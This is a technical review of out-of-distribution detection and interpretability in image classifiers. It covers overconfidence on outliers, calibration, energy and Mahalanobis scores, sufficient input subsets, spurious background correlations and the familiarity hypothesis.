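# Out-of-distribution confidence and the interpretability of neural network predictions

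## What confidence, outliers and explanations mean here

A neural network that classifies images gives each image a class and a number between 0 and 1, which engineers usually read as the network's confidence. This number is a rough guide to whether the class is right for images like those in the training set, but it can be badly misleading for other images. For example, a network trained on handwritten digits can only answer with one of the ten digits, so it will classify a photograph of a horse as a digit, quite possibly with a confidence near 0.9. An input that comes from a different distribution than the training data is called an out-of-distribution input, or outlier.

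Interpretability is the study of which parts of an input affect a network's output and which internal components carry that influence. If a confident prediction on an outlier relies on the same internal features that decide familiar inputs, the tools that explain ordinary predictions should also explain the overconfidence, and might help engineers fix it. If the confidence has a different source, even a good explanation of ordinary predictions won't help predict what the network will do on an outlier.

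*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) made the problem famous with images bred by an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm kept the images to which a trained network gave the highest score for some class, mutated them, and repeated. With LeNet, a small digit classifier, fewer than 50 rounds produced images that look nothing like digits but that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. Fooling AlexNet, then a standard network for ImageNet (1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes), took longer when the images were plain pixel noise. After 20,000 rounds its median confidence was only 21.59%, although the search found images at 99% or above for 45 classes. A different encoding, which favours symmetry and repetition, brought the median to 88.11% in 5,000 rounds.

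Many of the regular images contained fragments of their class that a viewer could pick out once told the label. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white ground, and the "starfish" had orange on the blue of water. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated fragments, confidence in many images fell, usually slightly. A person could see no such fragments in the noise that LeNet labelled as digits. The early evidence was therefore mixed, and it came from networks that are now more than ten years old.

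### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one unnormalised score per class, the logit, written $z_k$ for class $k$. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, and the largest of these is the confidence, also known as the maximum softmax probability:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}},\qquad \text{confidence}(x)=\max_k\, p_k(x)$$

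Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding ten to every logit leaves it unchanged. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, even modest gaps produce high confidence. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. The probabilities sum to one over the network's classes, with no share left for "none of these", so confidence is low only where several logits are close together.

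In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) turned this number into an outlier detector, a rule that scores each input and flags it past some threshold. Theirs flagged inputs with low confidence. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random ordinary input as more familiar than a random outlier. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Their digit classifier gave random Gaussian noise a mean confidence of 91%, but real digits usually scored higher still, and the AUROC was 90%. The rule did much worse on a grammar tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* text. With weblog sentences as the outliers, which are close to newswire in style, the mean confidence was 93% and the AUROC was 61%. Confidence can therefore be wrong as a probability and still be useful for ranking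 inputs, though how useful depends on the outliers.

Whether confidence is right as a probability is the question of calibration. Of 100 predictions made at 0.8, a calibrated network gets 80 right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the shortfall with the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over all $n$ predictions:

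$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" reports that a 5-layer LeNet from the 1990s had an average confidence close to its accuracy, whereas a 110-layer network from the 2010s was more accurate but far too confident. The paper's calibration methods assume that test data come from the same distribution as training data. Outliers break that assumption. When inputs belong to a class the network has no output for, every answer is wrong, so the calibration error on those inputs equals the average confidence.

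Guo and colleagues' preferred remedy was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant fitted on held-out data. It does little to help detect outliers. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about forty detection methods on common tests, and across its four image benchmarks temperature scaling raised AUROC by at most 2.3 points over plain softmax confidence.

### New classes, changed appearance, near and far

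An input can differ from the training data in two ways, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats as independent axes. A new-class shift, or semantic shift, introduces a category that was absent from training, such as bicycles. In a changed-appearance shift, or covariate shift, the categories stay the same but the images look different, as when a system trained on daytime pictures is used at night.

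A network that labels a blurred dog "dog" at 0.95 confidence may be justified, because the picture still shows a dog. If the network has no category for bicycles, no label it gives a bicycle is justified. Researchers disagree about which inputs count as outliers. Zhang and colleagues class blurred and stylised pictures of known categories as ordinary inputs, which a good detector should let through. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classes skin photographs with ink marks as outliers because the marks degrade the classifier's performance, even though the lesions belong to known categories. Two detectors with the same AUROC may therefore treat a smudged photograph differently, with one accepting it and the other flagging it as an outlier.

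Near outliers are meant to be hard to tell from the training data and far outliers easy, but benchmarks sort outliers into these groups in different ways. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes such as bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues sorted outliers by content: other everyday objects were near, while digits, textures and scenery were far. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they found no clean division by meaning, so they sorted the outlier sets by how well detectors did on them. Softmax confidence scored 76.0% on ImageNet's near outliers and 85.2% on its far ones, which follows from the sorting. On CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10 whose outliers they also sorted by content, softmax confidence scored higher on near outliers (80.3%) than on far ones (77.8%). The far group included digits and textures, which look nothing like the training images,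 so visual distance is a poor predictor of confidence.

### Scores that look past the softmax

Because softmax ignores the overall level of the logits, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it. The energy of an input, with the usual setting of the temperature at 1, is

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}$$

and lower energy marks a more familiar input. The logarithm of the softmax confidence equals $E(x)+z_{\max}(x)$, where $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit. On ordinary inputs training drives the first term down and the second up, so in the softmax the two signals largely cancel. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 network and a photograph of a house number. Its confidence on the house number was 0.99, against 1.0 on an ordinary image, while the energies were −7.11 and −11.19.

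Their results also show why one measure of a detector is seldom enough. FPR95 is the share of outliers that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, so lower is better. (Zhang and colleagues count outliers as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers.) The AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds instead of one. Energy cut the average FPR95 over six outlier sets from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On house numbers, the FPR95 fell from 48.5% to 35.6%, while the AUROC got worse by almost a percentage point.

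Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which affects neither the predicted class nor the confidence. Logits of 4 for "dog" and 0 for "car" give the same class and confidence as logits of 12 and 8, but the energies are −4.02 and −12.02. Some of that level may be unrelated to the input. *TriScore* (2026) points out that a trained classifier can give some classes larger logits regardless of the input, and the TriScore energy score first subtracts each class's average logit on ordinary data.

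A third score leaves the logits aside. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, took the activations $h(x)$ in the layer before the logits, computed the mean $\mu_c$ of each class over the training set and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, and measured the distance to the nearest class mean:

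$$M(x)=\max_c\; -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance with its sign reversed, so that higher means more familiar. The inverse covariance gives a deviation more weight the less ordinary inputs vary in that direction. Some of the low-variance directions may not affect any logit. With a CIFAR-10 network and house numbers as outliers, the distance alone lowered the FPR95 from 67.5% for softmax confidence to 45.5%. Adding a small, calculated perturbation to each input and combining the distances from several layers lowered it to 3.6%.

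Neither score is better on both networks tested by Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They ran both scores on two ImageNet classifiers, using outliers from new classes. On a vision transformer, energy averaged an AUROC of 70.8% and Mahalanobis distance 89.4%. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, energy averaged 87.1% and Mahalanobis distance 74.0%. Energy on the transformer separated handwritten digits from ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 52.7%, barely above chance, though this should be an easy task. Any claim about what "uncertainty" depends on therefore has to specify the score and the network.

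### Attribution, ablation and sparse autoencoders

In interpretability, a feature is a unit or direction inside the network that responds to some property of the input, such as fur. Pixels and words are input features. Class-defining features are those the network relies on to choose a class for ordinary inputs.

Attribution assigns each input feature or internal component a score for its contribution to an output. When the output is a weighted sum, each contribution is just weight times activation. Deep networks are not weighted sums, and methods that extend the idea to them give different results. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used a simple version. They masked pixels one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal reduced confidence least, until they had a minimal set that was enough on its own to keep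 confidence in the predicted class above a threshold such as 0.99. For larger images, they used the gradient of the confidence to choose many pixels at a time. An attribution explains only the quantity it targets, so the pixels that matter for a logit may differ from those that matter for the energy. A photograph with most of its pixels masked is also an outlier, so the method partly measures behaviour on strange inputs even when it starts from an ordinary one.

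In ablation, the experimenter removes a component's activation inside the network, or replaces it with a neutral value such as its average, then runs the remaining layers and records how the output changes. Unlike a correlation between a feature and an output, this is causal evidence. Ablation can still miss a cause when several components carry the same information, because the others still supply it when any one is removed. Nguyen and colleagues ablated only the image, by erasing parts of it, so their results did not show which internal features had responded to the fragments.

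Single units are often poor targets for ablation, since one unit may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that is meant to avoid this problem by rewriting a network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. In the version that Karmacharya and colleagues used, an encoder turns the activations of one layer into a list of feature strengths, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then reconstructs the original activations from the remaining strengths, and training minimises the squared reconstruction error. To name a feature, they gave a vision-language model the 25 training images that activated the feature most and asked what the images had in common. Both the dictionary and the names thus come from ordinary inputs. On an outlier, a feature labelled "fur" may be responding to something else, and the dictionary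 may be unable to represent part of the activation.

### One decision, two questions

Asking whether confidence on an outlier and the network's decisions rest on the same features can mean two things, and one of them has a quick answer. Do the features behind the confidence on an outlier explain the decision on that same outlier? With two classes they must. Let $d$ be the difference between the two logits. The sign of $d$ fixes the class, and the confidence is

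$$\sigma(|d|)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-|d|}}$$

so both follow from one number, and whatever accounts for $d$ accounts for both. With more classes the tie loosens a little. Logits of 2, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.79, and lowering the last to −10 raises it to 0.88, although the winner and its lead over the runner-up have not changed.

It is harder to determine whether those features also explain decisions on ordinary inputs. That requires examining a trained network, because no mathematical identity can settle it, and the answer could vary from one outlier to the next.

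A toy classifier makes the difference concrete. It has two classes, dog and car, and its dog-minus-car logit is

$$d = 3\cdot\text{snout} + 1\cdot\text{fur} + 2\cdot\text{grass} + 0.1\cdot(w_1+\dots+w_{40})$$

Grass has a positive weight because dogs stand on lawns more often than cars do in the training photographs. The forty weak features $w_i$ are faint patterns of edge and texture, each slightly more common in photographs of dogs. An ordinary dog, with snout and fur at 1 and everything else at 0, scores 4, which gives a confidence of 0.98. Outlier A is a cow on grass (fur 1, grass 1), outlier B is a texture that activates only the forty weak features, and outlier C is an image with an abnormally high fur value of 4.

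| Input | Score | Confidence | Grass removed | Snout, fur and grass removed | Activations capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| A: cow on grass | 3 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| B: texture | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| C: excessive fur | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The classifier labels all three outliers as dogs with high confidence, so the confidence figure alone cannot tell them apart, but ablation can. Removing grass lowers the confidence for the cow from 0.95 to 0.73, and fur accounts for what remains. Both features raise the dog score in the same way in ordinary photographs, where a dog on a lawn scores 6. An engineer who understood why the classifier recognises dogs could have predicted that it would mistake the cow for one.

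That engineer would have had no warning about the texture. Removing all three main features leaves the network's confidence at 0.98, and removing one weak feature only lowers the score from 4 to 3.9, which changes the confidence in the third decimal place. A search that tests features one at a time would find no cause. The confidence drops substantially only when many weak features are removed together. Removing all forty, which were inactive for the ordinary dog, lowers it to 0.50.

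Excessive fur is the disputed case. Removing fur brings the confidence to 0.50, which suggests that a class-defining feature is responsible. Capping activations at 1 instead, the highest value that fur reaches in the ordinary dog, brings it to 0.73 and doesn't change the results for the other inputs in the table. The input contains a familiar feature at an unfamiliar strength. Whether this counts as "the same feature" depends on whether the phrase means the same direction inside the network or the same direction within its usual range, and some of the disagreement in the literature is due to that choice of definition.

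Real networks do not come with a list of named features and weights, so researchers must find the features. They usually do this on ordinary data and then hope that they have found the features that matter on outliers. There are three competing views of what they will find.

One view is that outliers get confident predictions because they activate the features that decide ordinary inputs, as the cow does. This includes what Carter and colleagues call overinterpretation, where a network finds strong class evidence in patches that mean nothing to a person. A second view is that the confidence comes from something other than class evidence, such as scale or the sum of many faint responses. Its supporters can cite *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), which proves that for a common family of networks,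 almost any input gets a confidence close to 1 when multiplied by a large enough number. The third view is that confidence scores and explanations depend on the same learned representation, so both can fail when it fails on an outlier, and neither can reliably check the other.

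## The view that outliers are judged by the same features as ordinary inputs

Under this view, the typical confident outlier is like the toy classifier's cow on grass. The difficulty is that people often see no trace of the predicted class in images that fool networks. Supporters of the view therefore have to show, as Carter and colleagues tried to, that networks detect strong evidence for a class where people see none, and that they can classify ordinary photographs on such evidence too.

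### Confidence from two dozen pixels

They call the small set of pixels that their masking method leaves a *sufficient input subset*. Let $f_c(x)$ be the network's probability for class $c$, and let $x_S$ be the image $x$ with the average pixel value in place of every pixel outside the set $S$. The set is sufficient at threshold $\tau$ if

$$f_c(x_S)\ \ge\ \tau$$

The method, backward selection, works in two passes. In the first, the program masks the whole image one pixel at a time. At each step it tests every remaining pixel, masks the one whose removal lowers confidence the least, and puts that pixel on top of a stack. In the second pass, the program restores pixels from the top of the stack, starting with the last one masked, and stops as soon as the confidence reaches $\tau$.

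A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the first pass takes about half a million runs of the network. An ImageNet image of 299 by 299 pixels would take about four billion, so Carter and colleagues masked 100 pixels at a time. This faster search can return more pixels than necessary, but it checks every subset against the network, so each one is sufficient.

An image may have several sufficient subsets, and backward selection finds one of them. In the toy classifier, a dog on a lawn has snout, fur and grass at 1 and scores 6. At a threshold of 0.95, backward selection drops fur first, then grass, and keeps the snout, which scores 3 by itself. Fur and grass without the snout also score 3, so they are also sufficient for the decision.

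Carter and colleagues applied the method to three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. At a threshold of 0.99, the sufficient subsets averaged between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels. For the other tests, they kept a fixed 5% of each image, the roughly 50 pixels that backward selection removed last. The table gives each network's accuracy in per cent.

| Images used | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
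|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, full images | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Original network, selected 5% of pixels | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Original network, random 5% of pixels | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| New network, trained and tested on selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| New network, trained and tested on random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

Removing 95% of the pixels hardly affected the three networks' accuracy and raised their confidence slightly, by an average of 0.035, 0.016 and 0.012 respectively. Four participants who saw 100 of these reduced images labelled only 19.2% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people shown the complete photographs. Even with half the pixels visible, the participants labelled only 68.2% correctly.

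The pixels in these subsets come unaltered from ordinary photographs, unlike the evolved images of Nguyen and colleagues. If a few scattered pixels are enough to classify an ordinary photograph, an outlier that happens to contain a similar pattern could get its label the same way a real member of the class does, without a separate mechanism for outliers.

On ImageNet, with the standard Inception v3 network and a threshold of 0.9, the sufficient subsets averaged 9.1% of the image, and many of the pixels lay outside the object. The subset for a giant panda included bamboo, and the one for a traffic light was made up of sky. For a pizza, the subset followed the shape of the plate and the table behind it. Carter and colleagues point out that a network relying on these features might do badly on other round things on tables.

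### Are the masked images just more outliers?

A masked photograph is itself an outlier, so high confidence on it may reveal little about how the network classifies complete photographs. The results on random pixel subsets partly address this objection. These subsets are as sparse as the selected ones, yet the original networks classified them at chance level, so masking alone doesn't produce correct answers and the choice of pixels matters. However, this result only measures accuracy, and a network can still give wrong answers with high confidence on random pixels.

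Carter and colleagues put more weight on the retrained networks. A quirk in how one network reacts to masked images should be useless to a second network that starts from scratch, but the new networks learned from the selected pixels and did nearly as well as the originals had on full images. On this argument the pixels carry valid signals, meaning statistical regularities that hold in the training and test images alike, and any network that training rewards for accuracy may pick them up. Test accuracy can't expose the problem, because these signals improve test accuracy. Calibration doesn't remove it either. After temperature scaling, the average subset grew only from 2.4% to 2.9% of the image for ResNet20 and from 2.5% to 3.5% for ResNet18. (For VGG16 it grew to 8.3%, but only 23 test images still reached a confidence of 0.99.)

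The retraining result is weaker than it looks, though. Backward selection keeps the pixels that support the original network's prediction, in test images as well as training images, so the choice of pixels contains information about that prediction. A new network could score well by learning to infer the prediction from which pixels were kept. The paper's own results with mixed architectures fit this explanation, because each new network's accuracy was close to what the selecting network achieved on full images. ResNet20 reaches 92.5% on full images but reached 94.9% when trained on fifty pixels per image selected by ResNet18. ResNet18 reaches 95.2% on full images but reached 92.5% on pixels selected by ResNet20.

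Random subsets avoid this problem because the class plays no part in choosing them. New networks trained on random pixels classified about half the test images correctly, five times the rate of guessing. So sparse pixels do contain real evidence of the class, though less than the 92% to 95% suggests. Selecting the pixels adds even less on ImageNet. A new Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy on the selected tenth of each image's pixels and 64.5% on a random tenth, and its top-five accuracy was slightly higher on the random pixels (85.4% against 83.7%). However, a random tenth of an ImageNet photograph is almost 9,000 pixels, which may be enough for a person to recognise the object.

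One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, identical except for its random starting weights, got 25.8% on the same subsets, while ResNet20 got 29.2% and VGG16 got 27.5%. Carter and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that would each support accurate classification, and that every network learns its own selection of them. Backward selection may also partly find pixel combinations that happen to suit one network, because it searches a huge number of them for a confident response. Either way, an engineer would have to examine a particular network to predict its errors on outliers, because knowing the dataset would not be enough.

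The position of the pixels may also depend as much on the search method as on the network. On ImageNet, the sufficient subsets cluster along the borders of the image, which Carter and colleagues interpret as heavy reliance on backgrounds. But the faster search also produced border-heavy subsets on CIFAR-10, where the original search had found different sufficient subsets for the same network.

Images that a network misclassified had smaller sufficient subsets than images it classified correctly. This is surprising because the network was less confident about the misclassified images, so fewer of their pixels should have been removable. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with noise, blur and other corruptions.

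Carter and colleagues found two partial remedies, ensembling and input dropout. Ensembling averages the logits of several separately trained networks. Since a subset of pixels that makes one network confident rarely does the same for another, the ensemble needs more pixels to become confident. Its accuracy is also higher (96.1% with five ResNet18s, up from 95.2% with one). Input dropout deletes each pixel with a probability of 0.2 during both training and testing. It also enlarged the subsets, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 1 to 2.6 percentage points but raised it by 5 to 6 points on CIFAR-10-C. The evidence that larger subsets are better is indirect, since it comes from people classifying images more accurately when they see more of the pixels. CIFAR-10-C also contains only familiar classes, so these results don't show that either remedy lowers confidence on objects from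 new ones.

### Outliers that share a background

In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) used natural outliers rather than artificial ones such as masked photographs, and deliberately varied the suspected cause. They divided what an image shows into invariant features, which make it a member of its class, and environmental features, which only accompany the class in the training data. For a waterbird, the beak and claws are invariant and the water behind it is environmental. A *spurious outlier*, such as a boat on water, has the environmental features of a class but not the invariant ones.

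Ming and colleagues' main dataset, Waterbirds, shows waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell the two kinds apart, and set the share $r$ of birds that appear on the matching background. At $r=0.5$ the background carries no information about the bird, while at $r=0.9$ it matches the bird nine times out of ten. The spurious outliers were pictures of land and water from a scene collection. For comparison, they also used pictures of house numbers and two other scene collections, iSUN and LSUN, which they treat as sharing neither the birds nor the backgrounds. The table gives the energy score's FPR95, the percentage of outliers that the detector accepted, averaged over four training runs.

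| Outliers | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.7$ | $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenes (spurious) | 59.9 | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| House numbers | 15.3 | 25.5 | 43.9 |
| iSUN scenes | 19.7 | 43.2 | 57.4 |
| LSUN scenes | 22.6 | 43.3 | 52.7 |

The network's labels are the clearest sign of shared features. On average, it labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. In a second experiment, the network learned to tell grey hair from other hair in photographs of celebrities, where 82.9% of the grey-haired people were men. Bald men served as the spurious outliers, and the network labelled 86.5% of them as grey-haired. Someone who knew which background or gender went with each class in training could have predicted most of these errors.

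The FPR95 figures support the view less clearly than the labels do. For the spurious outliers, the whole increase came between $r=0.5$ and $r=0.7$, and the results varied by 12 to 13 points between runs. The detector also accepted 59.9% of these outliers when the background was uninformative. A natural explanation is that landscapes look like the training photographs, whether or not the scenery is evidence for a class. A bigger problem for the view is that the acceptance rate rose more for outliers without a shared background, from an average of 19.2% to 51.3%. House numbers contain no lakes or forests, so a shared background can't explain why the detector accepted more of them. The correlation seems to have damaged the detector more generally.

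The result is clearer in a third dataset, for which Ming and colleagues placed the digits 0 and 1 on four background colours and varied how strongly colour correlated with digit. The spurious outliers were other digits on the same colours. As colour went from uninformative to strongly predictive, the FPR95 rose from 5.4% to 13.5% and then 30.5% for these outliers, and from 0.2% to 0.4% and then 7.7% for outliers that shared neither digits nor colours with the training images.

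Changing the score helped with both kinds of outlier, but much less reliably with the spurious ones. On Waterbirds at $r=0.7$, Mahalanobis distance accepted 0.8% of the outliers without a shared background, compared with 37.4% for energy. It accepted 69.4% of the spurious outliers, compared with 74.2% for energy, and even the best of the five scores tested, which uses correlations between activations, accepted 58.3%. The coloured digits were easier: when colour was strongly predictive, Mahalanobis distance lowered the FPR95 for the spurious digits from 30.5% to 15.0%, and the correlation score lowered it to 4.3%. But both did worse than energy on the bald men. The activations evidently contain enough information to separate a house number from a bird, but how well they separate a spurious outlier from the training classes depends on the dataset.

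#### How background alone can produce any confidence

Ming and colleagues also derived how far an environmental feature can raise confidence. Suppose there are two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and that $\eta$ is the proportion of class 1. Write $u$ for the invariant features and $v$ for the environmental ones. Within a class, both follow normal distributions:

$$u\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_u,\ s_u^2 I),\qquad v\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_v,\ s_v^2 I)$$

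The values $\mu_u$ and $s_u$ are the same everywhere, whereas $\mu_v$ and $s_v$ can differ between training environments. A careful learner might try to avoid the background by using only signals whose relation to the class is the same in every environment. This precaution can fail. If the environments are no more numerous than the dimensions of $v$, and their means $\mu_v$ are linearly independent, there is always a direction $p$ of length 1 for which

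$$\beta=\frac{p^{\top}\mu_v}{s_v^2}$$

has the same positive value in all of them. Measured along that direction, the background looks as stable as the bird.

Now take a classifier that uses $u$ together with the single number $p^{\top}v$. For two normal distributions with equal variance and means of opposite sign, Bayes' rule gives log-odds that are linear in the features:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=-1)}=\frac{2\,\mu_u^{\top}u}{s_u^2}+2\beta\,p^{\top}v+\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

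A spurious outlier has some unrelated content in place of $u$. If that content is at right angles to $\mu_u$, the first term is zero and only the background and the class proportions remain. With $\sigma$ as the logistic function,

$$P(y=1)=\sigma\!\left(2\beta\,p^{\top}v+\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)$$

and solving for the background gives the value that produces any chosen confidence $q$ between 0 and 1:

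$$p^{\top}v=\frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{q\,(1-\eta)}{\eta\,(1-q)}$$

Whether such a background occurs in practice depends on how predictive the backgrounds were in training. If the classes are equally common and $s_v=1$, members of class 1 have an average background value of $\beta$. When $\beta=2$, a confidence of 0.99 requires a value of 1.15, which is below average, and a typical class 1 background with no bird in front of it gives a confidence of 0.9997. When $\beta=0.5$, the same confidence requires a value of 4.6, about four standard deviations above the average. The first outlier is like the toy classifier's cow, and the second is like its image with excessive fur, where a familiar feature is stronger than in almost any training image. The derivation covers both, and it shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training will produce it.

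### Detecting what is missing

A network whose features all serve its own classes might seem unable to detect outliers at all, yet detectors based on logits catch a good many of them. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, explain this without assuming that any feature responds to novelty. They study the maximum logit, which flags an input when its largest logit is low. The logit for class $k$ is a weighted sum of the activations $h_j$ in the layer before it (plus a constant, which does not matter here):

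$$z_k(x)=\sum_j w_{kj}\,h_j(x)$$

Most of the total for a familiar object comes from features that activate when some part of the object is present. An unfamiliar object has fewer of those parts, so fewer features activate and the total is smaller. According to the familiarity hypothesis, detectors of this kind mainly respond to the absence of familiar features.

Some of the evidence comes from the size of the activations. In earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, with six classes for training and the other four held back, objects from the new classes produced activation vectors with a smaller norm, or overall length. To find out why, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on a similar split and counted the active features. Images of known classes had about ten features with an activation above 1, compared with about six for images of new classes. The gap appeared at every threshold except the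 lowest. This finding helps explain why scores that use the overall level of the logits, such as energy, can detect outliers.

A smaller norm could also come from features that respond to the background. To check this, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with an outline drawn around each object. They trained a network on eight classes, including dogs, birds and trains, and held back seven others, including cats, cars and sofas. In each known-class image they blurred the object, left the background sharp and recorded which activations changed. They counted a feature as a presence feature for a class if blurring lowered its average activation for that class, and as an absence feature if blurring raised it.

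Since the logit is a sum, they could then calculate exactly how much each group of features contributed to the low score of a new object. Let $c_{jk}$ be the average contribution $w_{kj}h_j$ of feature $j$ to class $k$ on ordinary images, and $c_{ijk}$ its contribution on new image $i$. The shortfall due to that feature is

$$\delta_{ijk}=c_{jk}-c_{ijk}$$

In the image with the lowest maximum logit, presence features with a positive weight accounted for 6.23 of the shortfall. Absence features with a negative weight added 1.11, and all other features added 0.18. Across the 857 images from new classes, presence features with a positive weight explained nearly all the variation in the score.

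The result for the new objects with the highest logits matters more for overconfidence. Their shortfall from presence features was negative, which means that these features contributed more than they do for the average ordinary member of the predicted class. The images that the detector was most likely to miss had therefore strongly activated features that count towards the class on ordinary photographs. This evidence from inside a network directly supports the view. Ablating these features would give the same figures, because removing a last-layer feature subtracts exactly its contribution from the logit. However, blurring leaves the object's outline intact, so the test can miss features that respond only to the outline. The network was also a poor detector, with an AUROC of 67%, and it is unclear how much its behaviour resembles that of a good one. Sparse autoencoders allow a finer test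 of which features are active.

The hypothesis implies that an outlier with enough familiar features passes as ordinary, no matter what else it contains, and that an ordinary object lacking some of its usual features looks like an outlier. Dietterich and Guyer give the example of a photograph that contains both a known object and an unknown one. The known object activates its usual features and produces a high logit, so the unknown object goes unnoticed. They recommend locating the objects first and scoring each one separately.

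They also drew three predictions from the hypothesis and tested them:

- **The maximum logit should detect new classes better than Mahalanobis distance.** The maximum logit uses only the features that matter for the predicted class, whereas the distance counts every feature. On five tests the maximum logit did far better, for example with an AUROC of 88% against 60% on CIFAR-10 and 73% against 52% on the harder of two ImageNet tests.
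- **Hiding part of a known object should make it look new.** When they blurred the known objects in PASCAL and compared them with sharp images of new ones, the AUROC fell from 67% to 54%, close to guessing.
- **Training on extra classes should improve detection.** With ten known and ten new classes from CIFAR-100, adding the remaining 80 classes to the training data raised the AUROC from 76% to 89%, although the detector ignored the logits of those 80 classes.

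The first prediction has not held up in general. Karmacharya and colleagues found Mahalanobis distance almost 19 points better than energy, a close relative of the maximum logit, on a vision transformer. Ming and colleagues also found it far better on outliers that shared no background with the birds. The advantage of the maximum logit seems to depend on the network and the outliers, so it is weak evidence for a general account. The second result is more distinctive, because a detector that responded to new content should have distinguished a blurred dog from a sofa more easily, unless it responded to the blur itself as new. Almost any theory would predict the third result, since the network with extra classes was trained on far more varied images and probably learned better features of every kind.

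### No reason to learn the difference

Dietterich and Guyer suspect that reliance on familiarity is an inherent result of training without the new classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general argument against using classifiers as outlier detectors. Training a classifier to tell its own classes apart does not encourage it to learn features that separate those classes from everything else, unless those features also help with that task. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

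Li and colleagues illustrate the argument with small networks. They trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to learn features that separate dogs from cats, and in the layer before the logits the dogs almost entirely overlapped with the cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%. In another test, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence, and its scores matched those for real trucks so closely that no confidence threshold could have separated the two groups.

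The dogs classified as cats fit the shared-feature view well, because the two animals look alike. The dogs classified as trucks are harder to interpret. A network that only has to separate cars from trucks can use almost any difference between them, and Li and colleagues did not identify which difference led to the dogs being classified as trucks. It could be a real truck feature or one of the other causes that the rival views propose.

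Larger networks do better, but they still have the problem. Softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5% across three sets of outliers and 14 networks trained or fine-tuned on large image collections. With a ResNet-50, photographs of striped textures got confidence scores indistinguishable from those of ordinary images. The ImageNet classes include zebras and tigers, so shared features are a plausible cause here too, though the experiment didn't identify the cause.

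Li and colleagues found similar figures for BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It accepted 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs from a question-answering dataset. However, the caption pairs use the same three labels as the training data, which makes them more like photographs of known objects in a new style than photographs of new objects. Confident answers on them may therefore often be justified.

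Li and colleagues estimated how much of the failure is due to features that the network never learned. They trained a linear classifier on the network's last-layer activations, using labelled outliers that a real detector would not have. On a difficult set of images from new classes, even this "oracle" could not fully separate ImageNet images from outliers. Its AUROC was still more than 5 points short of perfect with the largest network they tested, which had been trained on internet-scale data. They call the remaining error irreducible, but that is true only for linear methods applied to that layer. A more flexible classifier, or one with access to earlier layers, might find differences that theirs missed.

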